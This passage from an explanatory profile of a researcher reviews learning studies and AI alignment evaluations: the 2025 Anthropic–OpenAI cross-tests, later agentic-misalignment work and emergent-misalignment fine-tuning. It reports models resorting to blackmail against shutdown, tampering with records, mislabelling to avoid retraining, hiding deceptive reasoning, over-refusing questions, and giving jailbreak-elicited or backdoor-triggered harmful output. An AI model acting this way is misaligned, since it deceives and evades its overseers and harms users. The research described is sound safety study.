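| Times the car crossed lane lines or left the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 2.1 higher | 6.6 lower |

All three differences between the groups were statistically significant. Coached students also completed more laps within the time limit, but that difference was not significant, and their driving did not become more consistent than the other group's. The final laps came straight after the practice, so the study doesn't show whether the skill lasted. It also doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to a real car.

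Students found the coaching about as helpful as the general help they had received earlier, but more challenging. One struggled with the steering practice and noticed no improvement until the final laps.

In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied how students learn to program, using records of each version of a program that students ran on Pencil Code, a free coding site. They trained one model on these real histories and another on artificial histories made by adding lines until the program was complete. Given a student's broken program, the model trained on real histories reached a working version 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 39% to 45% for the model trained on artificial ones.

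The team could also make the first model imitate a strong student. More of its programs then worked, but they were less like what the original student later wrote. A tutor built on such a model would have to balance correct code against the student's own approach. No students used the system in the study, so its effect on learning is unknown.

### Srivastava's own essays

In *Productive Struggle* (2025), Srivastava and Rose Wang, a fellow Stanford PhD student, argue that students need difficulties they can overcome. They worry that people who can always ask ChatGPT will get used to avoiding effort and understand less as a result. They still see a role for AI in education, which they write "isn't to eliminate struggle but to enhance it". In a note to the original Stanford AI Lab blog post, they compare AI with calculators, which did not remove the need to understand arithmetic.

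Their evidence supports some parts of this better than others. They cite HALIE and an earlier study of Srivastava's in which students learned to park a simulated car. Personalized training had students practise reversing, which frustrated them. They rated this training less helpful than the standard training, but parked better afterwards. This supports the claim that learners are poor judges of what teaches them.

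The essay uses Tutor CoPilot as an example of how AI can encourage useful effort. The system, which came from Wang's research, suggests hints and guiding questions to human tutors. In a randomized trial, students whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to pass their maths lesson tests. None of these studies tests whether easy access to answers leaves students with shallower knowledge, which is the main worry.

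In the November 2025 notes on Echo, the drug side-effect project, Srivastava describes working with AI as the person in charge. The project was for Agents4Science, a conference that required authors to use AI throughout and had AI systems review the papers. Srivastava set a six-hour limit and used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to help build a tool that searches Reddit posts for side effects that official sources have missed. The project's slides, *Echo*, include the example of a patient who reported sun sensitivity from the cancer drug dabrafenib in 2013, ten years before new safety information covered it.

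The idea was Srivastava's. Claude quickly wrote working code and a web interface that impressed Srivastava, but it did worse when the work needed judgement. Its method for collecting posts reached only the latest 1,000 in each forum, which was useless for finding old warnings, and Srivastava had to work around it. Claude also pointed to a US government database of reported side effects, which the tool used to score each finding:

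$$\text{score} = \ln(\text{number of official reports} + 1)$$

A score of zero means that the database has no matching report, so the tool treated the finding as new. Many of these findings were already well known to doctors, and after a long manual check Srivastava reported only five as apparently new. Claude also missed a closely related 2018 paper, even when asked for earlier work. The conference accepted 18.9% of submissions and chose Echo as a spotlight, but Srivastava was dissatisfied with Echo and concluded that AI is best for "acceleration, not direction".

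That judgement is based on one person's six-hour project with a 2024 model that was already old when the essay appeared. In 2026, AI systems did far more with less guidance. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), the resulting papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours, though CNN (October 2026) quoted a researcher in the field who suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

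AI can therefore now do more without constant correction than the essay suggests. It is less clear whether AI can choose good research questions, because the mathematics model worked on problems it was given and the amount of human guidance in the enzyme search is disputed. Srivastava's other reason for staying involved doesn't depend on the models' abilities. Deciding how to evaluate Echo was hard, and Srivastava wanted to do that thinking personally, calling it "the joy of research".

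## What has Srivastava contributed to research on AI alignment?

Srivastava has co-written two main pieces of alignment research. One is Anthropic's half of a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The other is the 2026 *Nature* paper on how fine-tuning a model for a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

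In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment evaluations on the other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. Srivastava is the second author of Anthropic's report, which suggests a substantial role but doesn't show what it was. In its report, OpenAI thanks Anthropic's researchers without naming them. Srivastava's contract job involved supporting research projects and writing, so Srivastava may have worked on the evaluations, the report or both.

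Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the results with those of its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI usually tested them with reasoning on.

Both companies tested the models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. They relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing tools didn't work well with that model's API. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, too late for the exercise.

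The companies used artificial scenarios that were meant to be difficult because they wanted to learn what harmful things a model might do if it had the chance, not how often it would do them in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns against exact comparisons, because each company knows its own models better and the two had different kinds of access.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, a Claude-based agent investigated each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns, and the researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model had an opportunity to do something harmful, such as leak documents.

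OpenAI's o3 had the best results and was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users make drugs or bioweapons, or plan terrorist attacks, much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. They often complied after little more than a direct request.

Anthropic's report is inconsistent about o4-mini. In the opening summary, Anthropic rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as its own models, and raises misuse concerns only about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The detailed text groups o4-mini with those two models and describes all three as having "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model" (quoted in VentureBeat). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) groups them the same way. The summary may give more weight to areas where o4-mini did well, but that doesn't fully explain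 the conflict, because the quoted line is also a general judgement. The detailed text is the better guide because it refers to specific behaviour. OpenAI also found o4-mini weak in some areas in its own tests.

Anthropic's opening summary reports sycophancy in every model except o3. o3 probably differed only in degree, since the unofficial summary lists some sycophancy in all the models. In the worst cases, a model objected at first but later agreed with a simulated user's delusions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. All the models would also attempt blackmail to avoid a shutdown if a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong reason. In tests of subtle sabotage, Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general.

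Because of its caution, o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of the most extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Two features of the method could have favoured Anthropic's models. Claude models summarized and scored much of the output, and most tests used a text format that doesn't follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have held back the reasoning models. Neither can explain why o3 did so well, but either could have made o4-mini look worse than it was. The researchers also wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

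### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested the instruction hierarchy, the rules for whose instructions take priority. A company that builds a product on a model can write a system message, such as an order to keep a password secret, and this should outrank a user's request. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the password test. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where users pushed a model to break the system message, but they had an advantage because OpenAI's testers had found those lines of attack by probing OpenAI's own models.

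Some of the failures in this test were good behaviour. One system message required the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice.

Claude did less well on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to produce forbidden content. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. An automated grader rated how harmful each response was, and the main score was 1 minus the average rating in the most harmful tenth, so higher scores were better. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.

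OpenAI's researchers checked the responses by hand and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap between Claude and the two OpenAI reasoning models. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to turn them away politely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Claude Opus 4 explained how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure. Claude's one real weakness was questions put in the past tense. For example, both Claude models answered a question about the most effective ways of promoting racism in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted it.

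Reasoning didn't always help. In another test, where the system message told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away answers, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Claude Opus 4 with it. Far-fetched stories about prizes and game shows fooled none of the models, but a calm user who claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching fooled all but one. OpenAI's models also accept a separate developer message, which Claude models don't. Using it raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, so the main comparison understates how well OpenAI's models can do in a real product.

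The largest difference was in hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. When OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors. On a second set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If one model answers 100 questions and another answers only 30, and each gets half right, the second makes 35 fewer errors but also gives 35 fewer correct answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does.

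Claude didn't always answer correctly even when it refused many questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 81% of music questions and got only 25% of the rest right.

OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside testing group, on 13 simulated tasks designed to elicit scheming. In one, a model can get a restricted tool only if it promises never to use it. In another, it has to finish an impossible piece of software. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had higher ones. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid explicit mentions of deception even when it went on to deceive, which would make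 it harder to monitor.

Both o3 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. A model may behave better when it recognizes a possible test, so low scheming rates are weaker evidence than they seem.

### What followed the exercise

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and in January 2026 it added 70 scenarios. Outside groups also became more involved. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier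 models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. One of the four was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 2025 exercise covered only models already public.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test 14 models from six developers. Srivastava is not an author, but Samuel Bowman worked on both this study and the 2025 report. In one scenario, a model works on the laptop of a startup founder who took $35,000 while closing the company and wants to hide it. In 20 runs per model, Grok 4.3 tampered with the company's records 19 times, GPT-5.5 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. In some of its other runs, GPT-5.5 disobeyed the founder and warned the investors. The team found its scenarios by searching for failures in particular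 models, so these rates are not a fair ranking.

Another experiment in the study is relevant to the 2025 report because it tested Claude models as graders. They had to label conversations as compliant or non-compliant. In each conversation, another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt included a warning that conversations labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train the behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the warning applied to the "compliant" label instead. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, but the model then mostly declined to give either label.

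Lynch and colleagues' result shows why a company shouldn't rely on its own models alone to score a comparison with a competitor's. It doesn't show that the older Claude models in the 2025 exercise graded dishonestly, because they chose conversations about issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral, such as mass surveillance.

### Emergent misalignment

In the *Nature* paper's central experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. But it also gave harmful advice on other subjects, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans, behavior the team calls emergent misalignment.

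To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and they discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

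Betley, Tan and colleagues had already reported the main result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The *Nature* paper has the same eight authors plus Srivastava. Srivastava therefore probably joined after the original discovery and worked on the new experiments or the writing, but the author lists don't show which. The *Nature* paper also cites Srivastava's earlier study of programmers and AI assistants as evidence that models can produce insecure code.

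The team compared several kinds of training data to find out what causes the effect:

| Training data for GPT-4o | Result |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 0% misaligned answers |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, openly requested by the user | No similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | More help with harmful requests, but no similar broad misalignment |
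| Number sequences from a model instructed to be "evil" | Misaligned answers, mostly to questions that resembled the training data |
| Number sequences from a model without that instruction | Misalignment at or near zero |

The most informative comparison used the same code, but the user had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This suggests that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. An assistant that gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it seems malicious, and the model may learn that general character along with the coding habit.

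Studies of models' internal activity support this explanation. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that training on insecure code strengthens certain patterns of internal activity. One of these patterns corresponds to a "toxic persona" and also becomes active on questions unrelated to code after the training. Other researchers have reduced misalignment by suppressing similar patterns. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

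One of the *Nature* paper's new experiments tested whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. The team fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on secure or insecure code and checked them every 10 steps. The two groups began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. By then they already differed in the code they wrote, but the insecure group was still getting better at its task, so stopping early enough to avoid misalignment would also leave the model less well trained.

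Another experiment ruled out the idea that the effect comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A version of Qwen without that training also became misaligned, at an even higher rate. The exact rates are uncertain because this version answered every question with code, and a script that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

Standard tests can also miss the problem. When the team asked models to answer in the form of Python code, misaligned answers became more common, and some models that had seemed unaffected gave them too. In another experiment, a model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code and then tests it only with ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

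The evidence is limited, partly because most of the training data came from language models rather than people. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on incorrect answers written by people, but those models also became less coherent, which makes the result harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues caution that answers to eight questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

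Wang and colleagues' results suggest that small amounts of bad data are less dangerous. In their tests, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared, and brief further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it. Filtering out suspicious examples may be less reliable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.
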